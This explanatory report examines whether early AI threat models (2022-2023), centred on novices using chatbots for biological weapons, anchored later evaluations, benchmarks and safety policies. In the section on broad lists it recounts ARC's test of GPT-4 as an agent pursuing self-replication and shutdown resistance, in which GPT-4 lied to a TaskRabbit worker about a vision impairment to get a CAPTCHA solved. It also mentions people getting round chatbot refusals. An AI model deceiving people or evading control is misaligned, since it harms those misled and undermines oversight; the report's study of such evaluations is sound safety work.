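# Anchoring and institutional inertia in early AI threat models

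## What is an AI threat model, and what would it mean for one to be anchored?

An AI threat model is a stated account of who or what could cause harm with an AI system, by which steps, and how bad the harm would be. AI companies and government institutes use threat models to decide what to test before a new system is released and what protections it needs. Computer security has used them for much longer. Defenders imagine an attacker, work out what the attacker would try, and build defenses against it.

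In 2022 and 2023, as large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) came into wide use, companies and researchers wrote new threat models for them. Most of these described a person typing questions into a chatbot, often someone with little training who wanted a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Many AI systems now work as agents, using tools and taking many steps towards a goal with little human direction. One view is that anchoring, a bias that psychologists have studied for fifty years, kept the early threat models influencing tests, company policies and laws for longer than was justified. The rival view is that the early priorities were sound and that people revised them often.

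### The parts of a threat model

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes recent threat models as attempts to turn abstract worries into structured descriptions of how harm could come about, often by identifying actors, capabilities and pathways. Readers can follow most arguments about threat models if they know five parts. The *actor* is whoever sets out to do the harm or, in some threat models, the AI system itself. The *tool* is the AI model together with whatever surrounds it, such as web search or the ability to run code. The *steps* are what the actor has to complete, and the *harm* is the result. The *baseline*, the easiest part to forget, is what the same actor could do without the model. The *uplift* is how much more the actor can do with the model than at the baseline.

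Each part of a threat model involves several choices. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, splits the actor alone into six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Money ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. A label like "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" leaves out most of the difference between an institution with a hundred staff and a lone graduate with a laptop and a free weekend. Zhang surveyed the published policies of twelve AI developers and found that some offered little more than such a label, while others described no actor at all.

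Some researchers put numbers on the parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build the yearly risk from one scenario out of four factors, which multiply together roughly like this:

expected harm per year = N × a × P × D

N is the number of actors who would try this kind of attack, and a is the number of attempts each one makes in a year. P is the probability that an attempt gets through every step, and D is the damage from a success. P is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each p is the chance of completing one step given that the earlier steps worked. Murray and colleagues first estimate the factors for a world with little or no use of AI, then estimate what a given model adds. Since data are scarce, they ask experts for ranges and run simulations over them.

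An invented example shows how much a threat model depends on the choice of actor. Suppose an attack has four steps and a novice has a 10% chance at each, so that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. An AI model that raises two of the steps to 50% makes success 25 times as likely, though the chance is still only 1 in 400. If an expert has an 80% chance at each step and a model raises two of them to 90%, the expert's chance of success goes from about 41% to about 52%. That is only about 1.3 times as likely, but the absolute gain is about 45 times the novice's. If everyone made the same number of attempts and each success did the same damage, novices would have to outnumber experts by more than 45 to one to account for more of the added harm. Two analysts could agree on all these figures and still disagree about which actor to worry about, because one looks at ratios and the other at total added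 harm.

The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a baseline of attackers who make negligible or no use of AI. Other studies compare people who have an AI model with people who have internet search. Zhang complains that evaluators who assume different adversaries measure changes from different baselines, often without noticing.

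### From a fear to a safeguard

One AI threat model involves a person with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a biological weapon. Real policies describe similar people. Zhang, for example, quotes Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". The fear is that such a person has the motive and some of the theory but lacks practical skill, which a chatbot could supply. Scholars of weapons programmes have long argued that the need for tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and struggle to write down, holds such programmes back.

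An analyst then asks which model capabilities would help this person get past the hard steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that worked in this order, from catastrophic outcomes to threat scenarios, then to the capabilities that would let an actor carry out a scenario. Companies test for these capabilities, and such tests are called capability evaluations.

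Exam questions are the simplest kind of test. One set that Zhang describes, VCT, has 322 questions written by virologists with doctorates to test the practical knowledge that laboratory work requires. An uplift trial comes closer to the original fear because it tests people who are using the models. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang also describes, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave one group of novices access to several leading language models and limited a similar group to internet search. The group with the models was about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks.

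The company next compares such results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said that stronger safeguards are needed. Companies publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks. A trial produces a ratio of correct answers, but a threshold is usually a phrase about giving real help to a certain kind of person. Someone therefore has to decide whether a fourfold gain on knowledge tasks amounts to real help with a weapon. Murray and colleagues object that the frameworks set thresholds for capabilities rather than for risk, and so can leave out facts about attackers, their targets and the path to harm.

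If the company decides that the model has crossed the threshold, it is obliged to apply the safeguards it promised. It might limit access to verified users at a lower threshold, or withhold the model from the public at a high one, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns.

A result below the threshold is weaker evidence than a result above it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because better tools or prompting may bring out more. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a set of security tests. When another team gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

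They also point out that evaluators look only for dangers they have thought of. The researchers in our example recruit novices because the threat model specifies a novice, so their results concern novices. A company could run such trials carefully for years and learn almost nothing about a state laboratory or an AI agent acting alone. A threat model can stay anchored this way because evaluators often have no reason to collect the evidence that might overturn it.

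### Anchoring in the laboratory

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune to produce a number between 0 and 100. Subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

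An anchor can also come from a person's own half-finished reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards far too little.

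In another of their examples, most subjects preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag with 90% red marbles, rather than once from a bag with 50%, even though the seven draws succeed only 48% of the time. People start from the high chance of a single step and adjust too little for the number of steps, so they overestimate the chance that a plan will work when every step has to go right. They also underestimate the chance that at least one of many possible failures will occur. Anchoring could therefore lead people to overestimate the chance of a particular multi-step attack and underestimate the chance that some attack will happen.

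The basic effect has replicated well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, ran four anchoring questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. All four effects appeared in every sample and were larger than in the original study. These anchors were plainly too high or too low, rather than random numbers from a wheel. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, but smaller or no effects when the anchor is a random number. The famous wheel experiment is therefore one of the less secure versions of the finding. Informed people chose early threat models for reasons, which should make those models stronger anchors than random numbers, as well as better starting points.

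Evidence on whether expertise protects people from anchoring is mixed. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), experienced legal professionals gave sentences that moved towards a prosecutor's demand even when they had set that demand themselves by throwing dice, and neither expertise nor experience reduced the effect. But *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the same meta-analysis, reports weaker anchoring among people with more knowledge. Both findings may hold if knowing the particular answer protects people and long practice in the field does little. If so, specialists in AI risk have little protection, because there is no track record of mass-casualty attacks with AI help from which to learn the answer.

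It is clearer that anchoring happens than why. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. If that were right, people with less time should give estimates closer to the anchor, but across four studies with 898 participants they did not. "Adjusting too little" is therefore safest as a description of people's final estimates, not of how they reach them. Nearly all of this research concerns individuals estimating single numbers within minutes. Applying it to a picture of an attacker that many organisations have shared for years is an analogy, so a claim of anchoring there needs its own evidence.

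### Anchoring, inertia, path dependence, or a good priority

A company might still spend most of its testing effort on the science graduate several years after agents became common. Its staff are anchored if they have seen the new evidence and still rate the graduate as the main danger, out of proportion to what that evidence supports. Anchoring is a fault of judgement, and it has to be assessed against what the staff could have known at the time, since hindsight makes everyone look anchored. The clearest evidence would come from people who started with different threat models and then received the same new information. If their views stayed apart, each still leaning towards its own starting point, anchoring would be a good explanation. A long run of small revisions in one direction is a weaker sign, because people who weigh evidence properly should not be able to predict which way their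 next revision will go. One such run proves little, though, since AI progress may have surprised everybody in the same way several times.

Institutional inertia is when an organisation keeps its rules, staff and routines after the reasons for them have gone. An example is a company whose staff changed their minds about a threat long ago but whose tests stayed the same. To detect inertia, an investigator would compare the date when the company accepted in writing that a new threat was serious with the date when its test plan, hiring or thresholds reflected this. Some delay is only the time the work takes, since a sound trial needs months of preparation, but a long delay that nobody defends on the merits is inertia.

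Path dependence can keep a company on the same course even if its people judge well and move fast. In a path-dependent process, early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, so the outcome depends on the order of events. A company that began with biology may have hired biologists, paid for question sets and built up a series of scores that are useful mainly for comparing each new model with the last. Switching to another threat means giving some of that up, so staying put may be the better choice for the company even where a newcomer would choose differently. Researchers can therefore look for path dependence by comparing established companies with newcomers. If organisations that faced the same evidence ended up with different tests, and the differences followed from what each had built first, then path dependence explains the differences. The three mechanisms can also reinforce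 one another. For example, a biology team hired under an early threat model may go on to supply most of the company's evidence about risk.

All of them have to be more convincing than a simpler explanation, which is that the priority persisted because it was still right. Tversky and Kahneman thought that mental shortcuts such as anchoring were "highly economical and usually effective", and there is nothing wrong with keeping a good first estimate when little has happened to change it. People misusing chatbots remained a threat after agents arrived. If anything, the fourfold gain in the March 2026 trial suggests that AI models can help novices more than they once did. A company that adds new threats to its list while keeping the old one may be right to do so.

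If a threat model has stayed the same for good reasons, analysts with no stake in it who start from current evidence should arrive at roughly the same ranking. The company should also be able to name findings that would change its priorities, and should have changed some of them when such findings came in. If the original reasons no longer hold and people defend the same conclusion with new ones, or with none, that is evidence against justified stability. Outsiders often cannot check these things. The developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* withholds the full steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency against security, and Jackson and colleagues count keeping track of a risk model's assumptions among the field's unsolved problems. Outsiders can usually see only the priority and the dates on which it changed, and these can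 look the same whether the judgement is sound or anchored.

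## What did the threat models of 2022 and 2023 assume, and why?

In 2022 and 2023, companies and researchers wrote about novices asking a chatbot for help with a weapon, but several also worried about states, trained scientists and AI systems acting on their own. Outside testers ran GPT-4 as an agent before OpenAI released it. The focus narrowed mostly when companies decided which risks to put first. They explained some of their reasons at the time, and these were fairly good, though one depended on a forecast that turned out to be partly wrong.

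### Specialist software and trained users

The AI threat model that drew wide attention in 2022 involved drug discovery software, not a chatbot. Organisers of a Swiss arms control conference had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company in North Carolina, to speak about how someone could misuse AI for drug discovery. To prepare, Fabio Urbina and colleagues took software that normally avoids toxic molecules and made it look for them instead. Hendrix (2022) reported in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* that the software proposed 40,000 molecules with high predicted toxicity within six hours. The researchers made none of them, so the experiment did not confirm that they were toxic. It did show how easily someone could redirect the software, as the later review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out.

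They were concerned about "an adversarial state or other actor looking for a technological edge" (quoted in King's College London, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022) rather than a novice.

The experiment had no baseline for comparison, which critics soon provided. In the blog post *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that people could misuse such software but called the chance of an AI-designed chemical agent posing a real threat "very, very low". The software cannot determine whether anyone could make a molecule cheaply or turn it into a usable weapon, and a state that wants chemical weapons already has lethal ones to choose from. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) largely agreed, although they worked at the two institutions that organise the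 conference. They recalled that 3D printing had once raised similar fears, which had not so far come true as expected. Still, they called the experiment a wake-up call and wanted arms control experts to keep watching the field.

Researchers still discussed specialist software after chatbots arrived. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models and biological design tools (AI systems that learn from biological data to design proteins and other agents) pose different risks. Language models could make existing methods accessible to more people, while design tools could increase the maximum harm a weapon could cause and would mainly help states and skilled groups. Some of the people Sandbrink thought a chatbot might have helped already had expertise. One had a doctorate in virology and was the lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult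 that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Others worked for Iraq's state weapons programme.

### Broad lists and an early test of agents

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. More than 50 took part. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, covers twelve kinds of risk, including disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity, weapons, economic effects and excessive trust in the model's answers. Another is "risky emergent behaviors", meaning abilities such as making long-term plans and gathering power or resources.

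ARC Evals, the evaluations team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested GPT-4 for those behaviours. The team turned the model into a basic agent by connecting it to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. The team then investigated whether such an agent, with a cloud server, a little money and access to a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down.

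The tasks included tricking a particular person with a phishing message, installing a language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. In one case, the model asked a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

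ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at the overall task of surviving and spreading on its own. The result was preliminary because ARC could not train the model further for the task and did not have the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both the further training and the final version. *ANCHOR* (2026) cites later studies in which 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves, so ARC was testing for a real ability before models had it.

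Two months after GPT-4's release, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, set out what a full range of tests should cover. The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. They listed nine dangerous capabilities:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- long-term planning
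- AI development
- situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it
- self-proliferation, the ability to escape and run copies of itself or other AI systems

The 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" defined extreme risks as harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe disruption of the social and political order. Because either a malicious person or the AI system itself could cause such harm, the paper called for testing a model's inclination to do harm as well as its ability. It even suggested that companies might need to test models before using them internally, for example as coding assistants for their own researchers. It left out structural risk, which depends mostly on how AI interacts with society and the economy, because tests of a model reveal less about it.

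The testing they described as already under way was not mainly about biology. It included ARC's work on self-proliferation, OpenAI's tests of hacking and of buying chemicals, and a Google DeepMind project on manipulation, in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

### The novice with a chatbot

The weapons section of the GPT-4 System Card contains the more familiar threat model. OpenAI's testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the model's information would be most useful to "individuals and non-state actors who do not have access to formal scientific training". It added that information alone is not enough to make a weapon, and that many of the answers were too vague or inaccurate to use. The testers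 were experts, so OpenAI was judging how useful the model would be to untrained people without having measured it.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four non-scientists spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses and outlined how a person might obtain them. They gave most of their answers freely, although two groups used known tricks to get round occasional refusals.

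As Sandbrink noted, the exercise could not measure uplift because no group attempted the same task with only a search engine. The participants had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, and they could search the web on their own devices. Soice and colleagues called their work a qualitative classroom exercise and acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert to reliably causing a pandemic. They still warned that, without safeguards, chatbots could greatly increase the number of people able to kill tens of millions.

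Anthropic used a clearer baseline, which was what a bad actor could do with internet access alone. Over six months, it spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts testing how much more such a person could do with its model. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic judged the effects "likely small today" but growing fairly fast. It published no figures because it considered the findings sensitive, so most readers could not check the judgement.

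The day before that post appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the results to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he warned of a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would supply all the knowledge that would-be attackers lacked, enabling more people to carry out a large biological attack.

### Where the focus narrowed

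In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at a summit in Britain. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. The declaration covered both deliberate misuse and AI systems that people fail to control.

The table compares the main threat models of the period.

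| Source and date | Actor | Tool | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King’s College London on the drug-discovery experiment, March 2022 | A hostile state or another actor seeking an edge | Specialist drug-discovery software | New chemical weapons | None |
| OpenAI, weapons tests, March 2023 | Mainly people without scientific training | GPT-4, mostly as a chatbot | CBRN weapons | Search engines |
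| OpenAI, replication test by ARC, March 2023 | The AI system itself | GPT-4 as an agent | An AI system that spreads and resists shutdown | None |
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Malicious people or the AI system itself | General-purpose AI, with and without added tools | Mass death, huge economic damage or political disruption | None |
| Soice and colleagues, June 2023 | People without scientific training | Chatbots | A pandemic | None |
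| Anthropic, July 2023 | A "bad actor" of unstated skill | Anthropic's own model | Biological weapons | Internet access |
| Amodei, July 2023 | People who lack expertise; in the longer term, autonomous AI | The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 | A large biological attack; also cyber, chemical and nuclear misuse | Google and textbooks |
| Bletchley Declaration, UK government, November 2023 | People misusing AI, or AI beyond human control | The most capable AI models | Catastrophe, especially through cybersecurity or biotechnology | None |

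Untrained people are the main actors in three of the eight rows, and an AI system acting on its own appears in four. The common description is therefore too simple. It fits the weapons research well, but weapons were only one item on most of the lists.

Priorities narrowed more than the lists of threats did. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests to cover as many plausible threat models as possible. In July, Amodei asked the Senate to give "top priority" to testing for national security risks, such as the misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials. Amodei said tests could also measure whether autonomous systems might escape control, and mentioned ARC's work, but presented such testing as a way to begin preparing for future systems. Anthropic chose biology as the "test project" for its new kind of red teaming, and expected risks such as deception to take longer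 to arrive.

The weapons threat also reached politicians in its simplest form. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, a later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, traces a path from the GPT-4 System Card and the MIT exercise, through a news story in *Science* and many other reports, to senior policymakers. Before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, and a US executive order that autumn addressed the same fear. This sequence suggests, but does not prove, that the documents caused the political concern.

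The dates also make it unlikely that everyone else anchored on the MIT exercise. OpenAI had begun recruiting its testers ten months before the paper came out in June 2023, and Anthropic had begun its biology project about five months before. The two companies may instead have heard the same concern from the same small community of experts.

### Why chatbots, novices and biology came first

Most AI products in 2023 were chatbots, so a company that planned for chatbots was planning for the products it sold. Amodei told the Senate that most AI systems "are passive and merely converse with users". In a post about the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that language models in September 2023 were "essentially chat interfaces". People had already started to build agents, as the ARC test shows, but these did not work well.

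That explains the choice of tool better than the choice of biology. In mid-2023, Anthropic thought its model added little to biological risk, so biological misuse, like autonomous AI, was mainly a future danger. Amodei cited a "mix of imminence and severity" as the reason to test for national security risks first. He expected the biological danger within two to three years but gave no date for the problems of controlling autonomous systems, which he classed as long-term. On severity, Soice and colleagues pointed out that COVID-19 had killed at least 20 million people, considerably more than a large nuclear explosion in a major city would.

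The forecast was for mid-2025 to mid-2026, two to three years after the testimony, so it can now be checked. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. By then its models could also browse the web, write and run code, use computers and carry out many steps on their own. The forecast about biology was reasonable, though the evidence has not settled it. The assumption that autonomy was clearly further off was weaker. Few people could have been confident in 2023 that this assumption was wrong, when ARC had just watched GPT-4 fail as an agent, but Amodei himself advised in the testimony that policy be made for the technology of two or three years ahead.

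Anthropic said that government audiences also mattered to it. Amodei wrote that long-term risks were abstract and "hard to approach from a policy perspective", and that it might be best to approach them indirectly, by addressing nearer risks as practice. Anthropic noted that governments are "naturally familiar" with national security, and hoped that this would help them work with companies. At the hearing, senators of both parties voiced alarm, and Reuters reported that they focused on the possibility of a biological attack. Anthropic saw biology's appeal to politicians as an advantage, but this doesn't prove that it chose biology for that reason, and it had started its project about six months before the hearing.

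The idea that companies chose weapons knowledge because it was easy to test is partly an inference. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests to be the hardest to build, since a model that behaves well in one setting may behave badly in another. Biosecurity experts can more easily judge whether a technical answer is correct, and Anthropic wanted to turn their knowledge into automated tests that it could repeat on later models. But Anthropic did not say it chose biology because it was easy to test. The work was easy only relative to the alternatives, since Anthropic wrote that such a project needs more than 100 hours of expert work.

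Specialists clearly shaped the drug-discovery experiment. An arms control conference raised the question, and the researchers admitted that the thought "had never previously struck us", as King's College London reported. Specialists' influence on the chatbot threat models is harder to establish. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks already "top of mind" among academics and AI firms. The MIT paper had five authors, two of whom were affiliated with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and one of those two also with the SecureDNA Foundation. The paper recommended screening DNA orders, which SecureDNA specialises in.

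Biosecurity experts probably made biology more prominent, but the influence could also have run the other way, because a company already worried about biological weapons would naturally consult them. Funding is an even weaker explanation. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research, yet Sandbrink described the risks as "still largely speculative" and called for controlled studies to test whether they were real.

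The COVID-19 pandemic is the least certain of the proposed reasons. It probably made a biological catastrophe easier to imagine, and Soice and colleagues used its death toll for comparison. But neither Anthropic's post on red teaming nor Amodei's written testimony mentions the pandemic.

### Doubts at the time

Some people who saw GPT-4 early were not very worried. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about ten hours testing it for OpenAI, mostly on a version without safeguards. She was looking for anything that made it much more dangerous than Google. She told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, "I didn’t think it was that scary." Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a policy institute, thought the model did not seem to provide the scientific steps between obtaining materials and having a weapon.

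John Burden, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone who wanted such a weapon. He was more concerned that a state or another bad actor might invest in AI built specifically to design harmful chemicals, the kind of threat the drug-discovery experiment had raised a year earlier. He was also concerned about AI in general, and had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4.

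The debate over biology was largely about what stops people from making weapons. According to a later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the main barrier is practical skill at handling living organisms, a form of tacit knowledge. If the work were easy, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. Sandbrink had partly answered this argument in 2023 by distinguishing kinds of tacit knowledge. Some is physical, such as skill with a pipette, and a chatbot can do little about that. Other tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that nobody has written down but someone could put into words, or of connections between several fields, and AI might supply both. The record of past failures is good evidence about attackers without AI, but it cannot show how much of the missing skill is of each kind, and in 2023 nobody had published a controlled study that could.

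Critics also disagreed about which mistake would do more harm. Von Csefalvay feared that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hindered research without stopping determined attackers. Soice and colleagues thought the possible harm from a failure in pandemic biology was too great to take chances, and wanted outside experts to evaluate every new language model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it.

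Both sides were mostly arguing about weapons. These critics wanted better baselines, more attention to practical skill or a closer look at specialist software, and none proposed that companies concentrate on autonomous agents instead. Kahn did say that the proliferation questions would matter if the technology changed significantly or people connected it to other systems. Gaulkin published Kahn's comments in the same month as GPT-4's release, and by then OpenAI had already added plugins that let the model search live websites.

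## How did the early assumptions shape the tests and the teams that run them?

If the danger is what a chatbot might tell someone, the obvious test is to ask it questions an attacker would need answered and grade the replies. From 2024 onwards, AI developers relied heavily on such tests to judge biological risk, and they kept using them after models had begun to do much more than answer questions. They also added tests of hacking, deception and independent action, some of them early, so the 2023 view of the danger never determined everything they tested.

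In 2023, testing a model for biological risk usually meant having experts talk to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, listed 18 public sources that described or mentioned tests for biological risk in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2024). Two of the three from 2023 were red-team exercises, in which people probe a model in open-ended conversation. Of the 15 from 2024, 11 used benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can repeat on every new model. Most benchmarks run automatically, so repeating one takes far less work than the 150 hours of expert time Anthropic put into its first biology project.

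### From threat models to exam questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows how researchers turned threat models into a test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Academics and technical consultants first wrote threat models for biology, computer security and chemistry, each a chain of stages that an attacker would go through. They then wrote four-choice questions about what the attacker might need to know along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the whole set cost more than $200,000. The paper reports 4,157 questions, but the version researchers now use is smaller, with 3,668 according to *ICCU* (2026), a study of how to remove knowledge from models.

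| Subject | Questions | Stages in the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 1,987 | Studying the target, finding flaws and writing attack code, breaking in, keeping control |
| Biology | 1,273 | Planning, design, building, testing and refining, release |
| Chemistry | 408 | Obtaining materials, making the substance, purifying it, moving it, using it |

Publishing dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions cover closely related knowledge, such as background that someone would have to learn first. To check whether these questions were a good substitute, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. The models did about as well on those as on the public ones.

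The exam's second purpose was to help researchers make models forget the material it covers. Li and colleagues developed a method that cut one model's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. This second purpose may be why many of the questions resemble a science quiz.

The tests kept the chatbot and the subject matter of the 2023 threat models but largely left out the untrained attacker. A WMDP score measures what a model knows when asked well-formed questions, and no novice takes part. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, even thought that WMDP leaned towards sophisticated threats. A state programme would ask about advanced techniques, while a small group of extremists would ask how to get any usable agent, and one overall score is of little use for judging either.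 The researchers added that an attacker must also choose a target and avoid detection, and that existing benchmarks did not seem to cover these non-biological tasks well.

LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024, also became common in developers' reports. It tests whether a model would make a useful assistant in a biology laboratory, using multiple-choice questions about experimental protocols, biological sequences and the figures in scientific papers. FutureHouse did not design it to measure danger, and parts of it are poorly suited to that use. In one part, the model has to find errors that the question writers inserted into published protocols. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that a real attacker could look up the correct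 protocol.

They had a higher opinion of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio released in 2025. Its 322 questions ask the model to work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment, often from a picture, and the writers tried to choose problems whose answers are not online. Many questions depend on the practical know-how that sceptics considered the main barrier to making a weapon. The test is also very hard, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

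Models quickly reached high scores on most of these tests. In early 2024, the two models in the WMDP paper scored 65.5% and 76.3% on biology, and 42.9% and 45.8% on computer security. By June 2025, according to Ho and Berg, WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, meaning that leading models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly distinguish between them. VCT was not yet saturated, although models had already outscored the experts. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of its quick biology tests. In April, researchers published *LABBench2* (2026), an improved successor to LAB-Bench.

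### What Epoch AI's review found

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI developers had published about their biological testing. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic described ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini, in a section noticeably shorter than those for some of its earlier models. Ho and Berg found nothing published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether those companies had done any such testing.

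Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Text-based tests cannot measure manual skill, and they barely address access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg did not regard either gap as decisive. Virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. They considered Anthropic largely justified in putting stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because the danger was plausible and nobody could rule it out.

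The sharpest complaint was that, outside the public benchmarks, companies described most of their tests too briefly for the reviewers to work out what the tests measured. One example was Anthropic's trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only internet access scored 25% on average, and Anthropic set its level for "significant additional risk" at five times that baseline. That is 125%, which makes sense only if scores can go above 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores or the marking scheme.

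A company has good reason to hide details that would help an attacker, but the range of a score probably wouldn't. A company also has a commercial interest in not finding risks that would slow a release. Tests by outsiders would help, but Ho and Berg found that they were less frequent and that testers might not get the newest models before release. Readers could therefore seldom learn how one company's model would do on another company's private test.

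To improve reporting, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed a checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, of what companies should disclose about a test. The first items are the threat model the test relates to and the results that would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability. They began with chemical and biological benchmarks, partly because people seemed to agree more about dangerous levels of ability there than in many other fields. That was a sensible place to start, but it also shows how an early priority can reinforce itself, since the field with the most previous work was the easiest to improve further.

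### Why a failure tells more than a pass

Li and colleagues warned from the start that a low WMDP score is a more reliable guide to a model's danger than a high one. A low-scoring model probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but even if a model has that knowledge and scores high, it may be unable to combine it into the long sequence of steps that leads to a weapon.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could really help a novice. Suppose also that a model that could help would pass the exam 98% of the time, and one that could not would still pass 70% of the time, because answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through the work. If the model fails, the chance that it could help a novice drops from 20% to under 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 26%.

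This reasoning depends on the testers getting the best performance they can from the model, which the first testers of GPT-4 Turbo did not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that testers may also allow a model less computing time or fewer attempts than later users will. If handicaps like these made a dangerous model fail 30% of the time in the example, it would fail as often as a harmless one, and the evaluator would learn nothing from a failure.

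A low average score can also hide a real danger. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that gets 75% of the questions wrong, but whose correct answers happen to add up to fairly complete instructions for one task.

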